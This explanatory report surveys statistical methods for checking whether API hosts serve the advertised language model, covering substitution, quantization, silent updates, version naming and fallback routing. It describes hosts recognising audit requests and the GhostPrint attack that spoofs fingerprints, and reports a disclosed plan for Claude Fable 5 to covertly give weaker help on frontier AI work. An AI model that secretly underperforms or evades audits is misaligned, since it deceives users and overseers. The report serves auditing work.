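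The Hamming kernel treats each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose the reference writes "hot day" half the time and "cold night" the other half, while the host writes "hot night" and "cold day" equally often. Each word has the same frequency at each position in both sets of outputs, so the MMD is exactly zero. Some kernels can distinguish any two distributions, but they tend to have low power with small samples.

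In simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, with answers of up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1. With 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered copies of five models. The copies were either quantized or watermarked, which means that the software nudged the choice of words into a hidden pattern. The median conceals large differences between models, including three that the researchers added later:

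| Model | Power against a 4-bit copy | Power against an 8-bit copy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test flagged the 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B no more often than the original. Complete swaps were much easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test had 100% power for every pair except some within the Llama family, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (75%). It also had more than 50% power against a copy of Llama 3 8B trained for one pass over 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts were not.

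### The audit of Llama hosts in summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine hosts, covering four Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers were consistent with Meta's weights at either 32 or 16 bits. They ran each test on ten samples at the 1% significance level and failed an endpoint if at least half of the runs rejected it. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
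|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| DeepInfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The 11 failures depended partly on the prompts. Fireworks passed every test that used Wikipedia text, but its copy of Llama 3.1 8B failed those that used programming tasks and general instructions.

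Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference's. When the prompt ended partway through a book citation, all three of the Perplexity answers printed in the paper gave the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988, while the reference's answers differed from one another. A lower temperature would have this effect, although the researchers had requested a temperature of 1 from every host. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

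One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that Liang did the work in his Stanford role and that the team shared nothing with Together AI or the other hosts before publication. The team released its code and about a million answers, so anyone can recalculate the results.

The test's uneven power is a bigger reason for caution about Together AI's passes. Together AI was one of only two hosts that disclosed changes that could affect answers, in its case quantization. Its Llama 3.1 samples came from "turbo" endpoints, the only ones it offered for those models at the time. If a turbo endpoint was serving Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits, the test would have had little chance of detecting the quantization. The pass on the 70B model is stronger evidence, because 8-bit copies of that model were easy to detect in the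 simulations. However, the audit compared characters, which gives the test less power than comparing tokens, as the simulations did.

The researchers also had to infer how the hosts prepared their prompts. Llama 3.1's default chat template inserts the current date. The hosts' reported prompt token counts showed that they were using the older Llama 3 template, which omits the date, so the researchers omitted it too. If they had kept the default template, the added date might have led them to flag honest hosts.

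### Honest differences and partial substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that such tests can reject the right model because of ordinary differences in software, and can pass a quantized copy or a host that swaps the model on only some requests. The abstract of a revised version calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and says that tests on text take many queries and miss subtle substitutions, while random variation in the computation defeats tests on logprobs. Cai and colleagues recommend trusted hardware instead.

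The arithmetic of the MMD explains why partial substitution is so hard to detect. With the Hamming kernel, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position. If a host swaps the model on a share $\rho$ of requests, every difference shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ and the MMD by $\rho^2$. In the colour example, suppose the host gives the altered copy's answer to 10% of requests. It will then say "blue" 87% of the time instead of 90%, and the MMD drops from 0.18 to

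$$(0.90 - 0.87)^2 + (0.10 - 0.13)^2 = 0.0018$$

This is a hundredth of the original distance, and chance variation between two samples could easily hide it. The host would still save money on a tenth of its traffic.

False alarms often come from a host's system prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) found that the prompt can make a text test wrongly indicate that an honest host is serving another model. It instead proposes putting the model in situations where it must choose a tool and comparing how often it picks each one. This method flagged all 630 pairs of different checkpoints in the paper's evaluation, but it only works for models that call tools.

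*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* uses a different statistic, based on ranks. The tester sends each ordinary-looking prompt to the host once, generates perhaps 100 answers to it locally, and checks where the host's answer ranks among them on a numerical score. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Too many very high or very low ranks suggest a different model. Sending each prompt only once makes the test harder for a host to recognise, but unusual settings on the host can still shift the ranks.

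### API-TAIL

In *API-TAIL* (October 2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues proposed a test that tolerates honest differences between hosts but still detects partial substitution. They reasoned that a changed setting shifts all of a host's answers together, whereas occasional substitution adds a few answers that look out of place.

The tester sends each prompt once and feeds the host's answer into a local copy of the advertised model. At each token $t$, the local copy gives a surprisal $s_t$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that the host returned. It also gives the surprisal to expect on average, $H_t$, and the variance, $\sigma_t^2$. The score for the whole answer is

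$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature that the tester assumes. An answer that is exactly as surprising as expected scores 0, and one that is three standard deviations more surprising scores 3.

Suppose a simplified Heron chooses between a common token (90%) and a rare one (10%) at every step. A 20-token answer then contains 2 rare tokens on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 1.34$. An answer with 7 rare tokens is $(7-2)/1.34 \approx 3.7$ standard deviations above average, which is suspicious. At a temperature of 1.5, though, the rare token's probability rises to about 19%, so answers contain 3.8 rare tokens on average and the same answer is only 1.9 standard deviations above average.

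A tester who doesn't know the host's temperature therefore can't interpret a single score. API-TAIL tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. If the host runs everything at a higher temperature, the fitted temperature accounts for the shift in scores. But if a tenth of the answers come from another model, the rest keep the fitted temperature roughly the same, so the other model's answers may still stand out.

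The last step is to count the answers that score above 3. Besides changing the temperature, some honest hosts cut off unlikely tokens, penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. To allow for this, Mei and colleagues generated answers locally under 16 to 19 such set-ups and recorded, for each, a count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold, which came to between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

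The researchers tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, using real answers from hosts on OpenRouter. In one set, each answer had at most 30 tokens and was generated at a fixed temperature. In the other, answers had up to 400 tokens and used each host's default settings. Across 26 endpoints they classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and most endpoints were well under 1%.

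Statistical power was measured by mixing in real answers from other models. The table shows how often API-TAIL flagged a batch of 200 answers when about 10% came from the substitute model.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
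| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The three weak results all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, because the newer model rarely assigns its answers low probability. On long answers from the developer's own platform, power stayed at or below 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped. The test could detect the same model when an outside host served it, so detection can depend on how a substitute is served.

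When Mei and colleagues required Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to tolerate the same range of honest set-ups, both had zero power against the main substitutes on short answers. The comparison put Model Equality Testing at a disadvantage by giving it only two answers per prompt from each side. But in a separate check with the usual 10 answers, it still had zero power against two substitutes, even when they supplied a quarter of the answers. Tolerating many honest set-ups raises the threshold for flagging an endpoint, and the MMD of a partly swapped endpoint is too small to reach it.

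An API-TAIL audit costs less than 16 cents in requests and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. The tester needs the advertised model's weights but not logprobs from the host.

### How the researchers decided which hosts were honest

The false-alarm rate means little unless the 26 "honest" endpoints served the right model, which Mei and colleagues could not confirm directly. They relied on what the hosts said about precision and system prompts, and on a 20-prompt check that each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. These would not necessarily expose a host that lied about its weights.

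Such a mistake would not make the 6.9% figure too low, since it is the highest rate among all 26 endpoints, including any that were truly honest. The larger problem is that the figure excludes 10 other endpoints, which the researchers grouped separately because the hosts used 4-bit weights, added a documented system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. API-TAIL flagged six of these more than 10% of the time on long answers, including one that openly added a system prompt (99%) and one whose only known peculiarity was ignoring the temperature (13%). None of these practices amounts to secretly swapping the model. A tester who picked a host at random from OpenRouter would therefore face a false alarm risk higher than 6.9%.

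The result also depends on which honest set-ups the tester anticipates. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B penalises repeated words on its own endpoint. When the researchers removed such penalties from their list of honest set-ups, API-TAIL flagged that endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers. They had included penalties because they had found the developer using one in an earlier study. Another host might use a setting that nobody has studied.

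API-TAIL answers only part of the objection from Cai and colleagues. It often detects partial substitution, but it treats some quantization as legitimate and includes reduced-precision copies among its honest set-ups, so finding out whether a host has quantized a model requires another test. On short answers, all the 4-bit endpoints passed nearly every audit. On long answers, the three Qwen endpoints always passed, while the five Gemma endpoints failed between 2% and 53% of the time.

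### Ventor-QTest's average and extreme measures

Ventor-QTest, the August 2026 test behind the 12-prompt comparison of DeepSeek hosts described earlier, has an average measure and an extreme one. Each prompt asks for a choice between two to four digits, sometimes with stated odds. The reference supplies its probability $\pi_i$ for each digit, and 50 repeated requests to the host give an estimate of the host's own probability, $\theta_i$. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

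$$D = \sum_i \theta_i \ln \frac{\theta_i}{\pi_i}$$

If the reference returns "1" in 70% of cases and "2" in 30%, and the host returns each half the time, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.3) \approx 0.09$. To get the average measure, Wu and colleagues subtract the amount that chance alone would produce, then take the mean over the 12 prompts. The 600 requests to one host cost about a third of a cent.

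An average can hide occasional lapses, so the extreme measure uses longer texts. Wu and colleagues have the host generate 500 tokens, then use the reference to calculate each token's surprisal minus its expected surprisal. The text's score is the absolute value of the average difference. They repeat this 20 times and look at the largest scores. The calculation resembles API-TAIL's score but does not adjust for temperature. It can also miss a change, because text that differs from the reference's but is less varied may be no more surprising overall.

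Wu and colleagues then ran two benchmarks on each service. The table gives the scores on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks.

| Service | Average measure | Largest of 20 long texts | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | −0.001 | 0.035 | 53.9% |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.035 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.060 | 37.1% |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.159 | 0.029 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.020 | 42.7% |
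| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.050 | 58.4% |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.029 | 50.6% |

The average measure is almost uncorrelated with these scores (0.08). Aliyun was by far the furthest from the official service on digit choices but solved only three fewer tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ark and StreamLake solved more tasks than DeepSeek did. On GPQA, all seven services scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, with overlapping margins of error, so there was little variation to predict. The extreme measure predicted GPQA scores no better than the average one did.

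DigitalOcean, whose long texts strayed furthest, also had the lowest Terminal-Bench score, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, which a slow server could cause even with the right weights. Wu and colleagues also ran the long-text tests and the benchmark at different times, so they can't tell whether the lapses they measured caused any of the failures. StreamLake had the second-best score despite having the second most extreme text.

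### Fingerprints from random choices

The tests so far compare a host with one reference. A fingerprint records behaviour that distinguishes a model from many others, so a tester can also use it to try to identify the model behind an endpoint. Two methods published in July 2026 fingerprint models by how they make supposedly random choices.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number, colour or animal in four languages, usually 30 times each, at a total cost of $34.44. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner split each model's answers in half and used the distance between two halves to decide whether they came from the same model. With the full set of questions, the method misjudged 7.3% of same-model pairs and 7.3% of different-model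 pairs.

The 7.3% does not fully account for honest differences between hosts, because both halves came from the same mix of hosts. For 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, the typical distance was 0.23, compared with 0.14 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 for different models. In 10 of the 34 pairs, the hosts' answers were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4's answers differed noticeably between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI, with a distance of 0.39.

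The second method, IRIS, asks for random digits or strings and also estimates how much traffic a host has diverted. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, first collect answers from the genuine model and from possible substitutes, and train a classifier on them. They then count "tells", answers that look unlike the genuine model's. If the genuine model produces tells at a rate $\alpha$, the substitute at a rate $q$ and the host at a rate $f$, the estimated share of swapped requests is

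$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{f - \alpha}{q - \alpha}$$

For example, the estimate is 30% when $\alpha = 2\%$, $q = 80\%$ and $f = 25.4\%$. In simulations with 17 commercial models, a test using 80 requests detected 30% substitution with an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs, many of them closely related models, because their answers were too similar to tell apart.

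When IRIS compared real hosts of the same open model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. The paper attributes this to genuine differences in quantization and low-level software, so a flag alone does not show that a host swapped the model.

### Hosts that recognise the test

All these methods assume that the host treats the tester like any other customer. If the host recognises test requests and sends only those to the genuine model, no statistic calculated from the answers the tester receives can reveal the swap. The test flags this host exactly as often as an honest one, so its power falls to its false-alarm rate.

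A host can more easily recognise tests that repeat their prompts. Model Equality Testing sends each prompt 10 times, Bruckner's method sends each question 15 or 30 times, and Ventor-QTest sends each prompt 50 times. The rank-based test and API-TAIL send each prompt only once, and API-TAIL's prompts include real conversations. Bruckner proposes rewording and translating his questions, but has not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording. He argues that a host able to imitate a model's answers to any everyday question would more or less have to run that model. However, a host only needs to imitate the answers that a particular test examines. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack called GhostPrint, in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to spoof such fingerprints.

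A customer could save the answers to their normal requests and score them later with API-TAIL, so they would not need to send special test requests. The host would then have no test to recognise, but it could still give that customer better service than others. The customer would need the published weights and a threshold calibrated on prompts like their own.

### What a flagged endpoint shows

If the test keeps its stated false-alarm rate, a positive result is evidence that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference's on the tested prompts by more than any honest variation the test allows for. The probability that the host is cheating also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 10 of 200 endpoints swap a tenth of their answers, and a test detects such swaps 69% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will flag about 7 of those 10 endpoints and about 9 or 10 of the 190 honest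 ones, so most of the flagged endpoints will be honest.

Repeating the test with new prompts removes false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a permanent setting on the host that the test doesn't allow for. API-TAIL would keep flagging the host with its own system prompt, and a tester might mistake this consistency for proof that the model was swapped or altered.

A tester can look for the cause by trying different references. If an endpoint fails a test against the 16-bit weights but is consistent with a 4-bit copy, quantization is a likely explanation. Changing the template or temperature of the local copy can test other explanations. A match doesn't rule out a different cause with the same effect, and it doesn't establish intent. Bruckner therefore presents his findings as statistical deviations, lists updated weights, approved quantization and caching as possible innocent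 causes, and publishes the raw data so that hosts can contest the findings.

A difference isn't necessarily harmful either. When Gao and colleagues compared copies of the same Llama models on programming tasks, the MMD between their outputs explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. In some pairs with a large MMD, both copies got fewer than 10% of the tasks right but failed in different ways. To find out whether a flagged endpoint is worse for their own work, customers have to run that work on both the endpoint and the reference and compare the results.

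## Why can closed models that change silently not be checked in the same way?

A tester who suspects a host of altering an open model can download the published weights, run them and compare the answers with the host's. Nobody outside the developer can do this for a closed model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude, because the developer does not publish the weights.

Suppose that Heron's developer had kept its weights private too. Let $E$ be the probability distribution of answers from the version the developer evaluated, and $Q_t$ the distribution of answers from the Heron service on day $t$. A customer who wants to know whether $Q_t = E$ can collect as many answers from $Q_t$ as they can pay for but none from $E$, so they cannot run a statistical test that compares samples from the two.

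They can still compare $Q_t$ with $Q_s$, the same service on an earlier day. If the two differ, at most one matches the evaluated version, and if they agree, either both match or neither does. For example, a service that has run a 4-bit copy since its first day would pass every such comparison.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) describe the same problem in terms of names in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. A name such as "gpt-4o" refers to a configuration of weights, system prompt, filters, settings and hardware. They call a safety claim "bound" if the name refers to the same configuration wherever and whenever people rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the system somebody tested, but nobody can later identify that system. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. The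 model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held.

### What outsiders can compare instead

Besides a service's own past, outsiders have two substitutes for the missing reference. One is another company that hosts the same model. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, and Amazon sells Anthropic's through Bedrock. But the other host gets the model from the developer, so both services could be running the same altered version. Their outputs can also differ even when the model hasn't been altered. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks. Zhang and colleagues' IRIS test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts of the same model, which suggests that such differences are the norm. When two hosts differ, an outsider can't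 tell which is closer to the evaluated version.

A second host is more useful once the developer has retired a model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Bedrock listed it until 10 September, so researchers could still try to repeat old experiments there for another 143 days.

The other substitute is to compare results with the developer's published scores. If Heron's system card reports 80% on a public test of 200 questions, the standard error of a customer's own result is about 2.8 points, so a score of 77% would not be unusual even if the model were the same. A different model could also score 80%. A large shortfall is more informative, but it doesn't reveal the cause. When o3 scored lower after release than in OpenAI's announcement, outsiders knew the model had changed only because OpenAI confirmed it.

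### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Since outsiders can at least detect change, researchers have tried to make this cheap enough to do constantly. In the logprob tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues, the tester sends the letter "x" again and again and asks for one token of reply, together with the logprobs of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate, so the tester compares averages. If token $i$ has an average logprob of $\bar{a}_i$ in one period and $\bar{b}_i$ in another, and $n$ tokens appear in all, the distance between the periods is

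$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

Suppose one token averages −0.50 on Monday and −0.62 on Tuesday, and another averages −1.60 and then −1.40. Then $S = (0.12 + 0.20)/2 = 0.16$. To see whether chance could produce this difference, the tester pools the two days' replies, splits them at random many times, and computes $S$ for each split, as in Model Equality Testing. If very few splits give an $S$ of 0.16 or more, the service has probably changed.

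Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It could detect a single step of extra training on one conversation. Across all the copies, it gave an altered model a higher distance than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

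They then watched 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which might seem to suggest that closed models are far more stable. But most of the endpoints served open models, so the fair comparison is the number of changes per year of watching one endpoint:

| Company | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
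|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Seven other hosts | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| All | 189 | 42.8 | 37 | 0.9 |

OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.3 per endpoint per year, about a quarter of the rate at the other seven hosts. If all endpoints had changed equally often, these three companies would have had about 10 of the 37 changes. Closed models seemed more stable, but by less than one might assume from the other hosts having 34 of the 37 changes. At least one of Azure's two changes was on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while OpenAI's own endpoints showed none.

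The live study could have missed changes to OpenAI's models, even though it reported none. The researchers judged roughly 375,000 hourly readings across the study, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced thousands of false alarms. They therefore reported a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The study would have missed the change of 0.16 in the example, and probably the change from a single step of training.

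When asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one flagged change was probably harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer.

Logprob tracking also requires a service to return logprobs. In the study, 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints tested did so. Neither Anthropic nor Google is among the ten companies in the study.

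### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Chauvin and colleagues designed a second method, B3IT, that needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which the model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose the two tokens have equal logits and a small update raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need well over 100,000 requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of requests would reveal the change.

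The tester finds such prompts by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those whose first output token varies. Exact ties should be rare, but rounding turns many near-ties into ties. With 1,000 candidate prompts, the researchers found at least one such prompt on 73% of 131 endpoints.

The tester records 50 replies to each tied prompt as a reference and later collects 3 new ones. In the simplest form of the test, a token that appears in one sample but not in the other counts as a change. If $k$ tokens are equally likely, a single reply misses any given one of them with probability $q = 1 - 1/k$. With $R$ reference replies and $N$ new ones, the false-alarm rate is at most

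$$k\,q^{R} + k\,q^{N}$$

For two tied tokens, 50 reference replies and 3 new ones, this is

$$2\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{50} + 2\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{3} \approx 0 + 0.25 = 0.25$$

The first term is negligible, because 50 replies will almost certainly include both tokens. The second is the chance that three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. Someone who checked an unchanged endpoint once a day with a single prompt would get a false alarm about every four days.

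B3IT therefore averages over five prompts. For each one, the tester adds up the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies and halves the total. If the reference is evenly split and the three new replies are identical, the result is 0.5. If they split two to one, it is about 0.17. An update that breaks all five ties gives an average of 0.5. On an unchanged endpoint, the average reaches 0.5 only if each of the five prompts gives three identical replies, which has a probability of $(1/4)^5$, or about 1 in 1,000. Real ties are less even, but averaging still helps.

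The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. One was Together AI's announced redirect from Mistral 7B, so the method detected at least one real swap.

Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is a rate of about 2.4 a year per endpoint, nearly three times the average in the logprob study. The second study used a different threshold and a different set of endpoints, all of which had at least one tied prompt, so the higher rate isn't evidence that silent changes became more common.

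B3IT can fail on models that reason before they answer. It failed on two Amazon endpoints because Amazon hides the reasoning, so the tester never sees the first token. Many closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, and the method may not work on those either.

### What developers promise about dated versions

Developers mainly use dated versions to give customers the stability they want. A name like gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is supposed to refer to the same snapshot for as long as OpenAI offers it, while gpt-4o is an alias that OpenAI can point at a newer one. Google states that the alias of a Gemini model "always points to the latest stable model". Anthropic states in its documentation that its aliases "update over time", but since the Claude 4.6 generation it has also used names without a date for fixed versions. Customers therefore can't always tell from the name whether a version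 is fixed.

Abraham and Bucknall took these quotations from the companies' documentation when they scored how nine developers disclose changes. All nine offer versioned names, and five also document names that customers can pin, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven developers with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot it runs.

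A fixed name also has to refer to the version that the developer evaluated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't connect the names. Anthropic came closest to meeting this requirement, because its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several snapshots, including some without safeguards.

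A reply from Anthropic's service includes a model name, but Anthropic's own server fills it in, so the customer has to trust that it is correct. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets an outsider confirm that a reply came from the version described in a safety report. One of them did all the scoring and the other checked the evidence, so other people might score individual items differently. They searched specifically for counterexamples to the scores of zero.

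OpenAI's older interface returns a more detailed label, a code called `system_fingerprint` that is meant to identify the configuration behind each reply. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, keeping the prompt, settings and account the same. The four dated model names they tested returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of any model's replies.

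A dated model name does not guarantee one stable configuration, but changes in the `system_fingerprint` codes don't show that OpenAI changed any weights. Logprob tracking found no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, and the codes may largely distinguish one group of servers from another. OpenAI has not published exactly what the codes cover, so a customer who sees a new one can't tell whether the model has changed or only the server. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

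Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a hash. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found between a test and a service, and argue that it lets an evaluator verify that the files are identical. But customers never receive the files, so they can't compute the hash themselves. They have to trust Replicate's label, although it is more precise than a date.

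### Faults and updates under an unchanged name

Developers have good reasons to keep changing a service, such as fixing bugs, responding to new jailbreaks, reducing delays and cutting costs. When OpenAI quickly rolled back an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, that too changed the model under the same name. Some changes also go wrong without the developer noticing.

Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025 and grew worse in the last week. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found it had also affected Opus 3. Chauvin and colleagues, citing the company's postmortem, report that the problems affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Anthropic said that it never intentionally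 degrades its models and that detailed reports from users had helped it find the bugs.

Anthropic had the weights, the test results and the server logs, and it still missed the problem for weeks. A reference helps only if someone regularly compares the live service with it. Outside monitoring might not have done much better, because a fault that affects a minority of requests is hard to detect in a small sample. Even at the peak, only about 2 of the 15 new replies in a B3IT check would have come from affected requests.

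In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It told users about this in the program and reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the program clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
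- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Scores on one evaluation fell by 3%, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic's ordinary tests did not catch the last problem before release, and unrelated experiments made the second hard for its staff to reproduce. The company says its API, which programmers use to call the model directly, was unaffected. A monitor that sent test prompts to the API would therefore have correctly found nothing wrong while people using the same models through Claude Code were getting worse results.

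Anthropic disclosed another change, but where few customers would look. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wrote in one paragraph of the 319-page system card that the model would deliberately give less effective help with frontier AI development, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and the next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the restriction visible.

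Outsiders learned of this restriction because Anthropic had written it down. Testing would have been a poor way to discover it. Sending the letter "x" would never have triggered it. A tester who copied ordinary traffic would have needed about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and would then have had to recognise the affected answer as weaker than it should be.

### Requests that another model answers

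Fable 5's other restrictions were visible from the start. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model could answer instead. Anthropic has since extended this system to more models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 passes flagged questions about frontier AI development to Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

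Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that programmers whose requests are flagged get a refusal by default, which usually names the policy area. If they turn on fallbacks, the API sends the flagged request to another model, and the reply gives that model's name and includes a marker where it took over. For about an hour afterwards, turns in the same conversation may go straight to the second model. Those replies still carry its name but have no marker, because the first model never received the request. An evaluator who counts only the markers will therefore undercount the second model's answers. Anthropic does not publish which fallback it uses by default for each model and policy area.

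The UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, Inspect, now records which model produced each reply, according to *Fallbacks*, part of the tool's documentation. The feature works only with Anthropic's own API, and Inspect ignores the setting when an evaluator uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Fallbacks aren't limited to Anthropic's models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the index scores it cites for both Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are for "deployed systems with fallbacks". These scores describe what a customer receives rather than the performance of a single set of weights.

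### Is it really impossible to check a closed model?

Outside evaluators learned a good deal about Fable 5, although *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, argues that these safeguards made it "impossible" to measure the model's capabilities directly. Vals AI, a testing company, scored the model in two ways on the GPQA Diamond science questions. The score was 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. About 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score therefore came from the older model. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods differed by only 0.22 points.

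Another group of evaluators separated the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs for AI agents, by whether Fable 5 handled them alone or Opus 4.8 took over. The pass rate was 22.8% when Fable 5 worked alone and 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the switch. But results like these can contradict a developer's claim, and a customer who needs help with biology can see that the headline score does not apply. However, no retest can show that the weights behind the service are the ones described in the system card.

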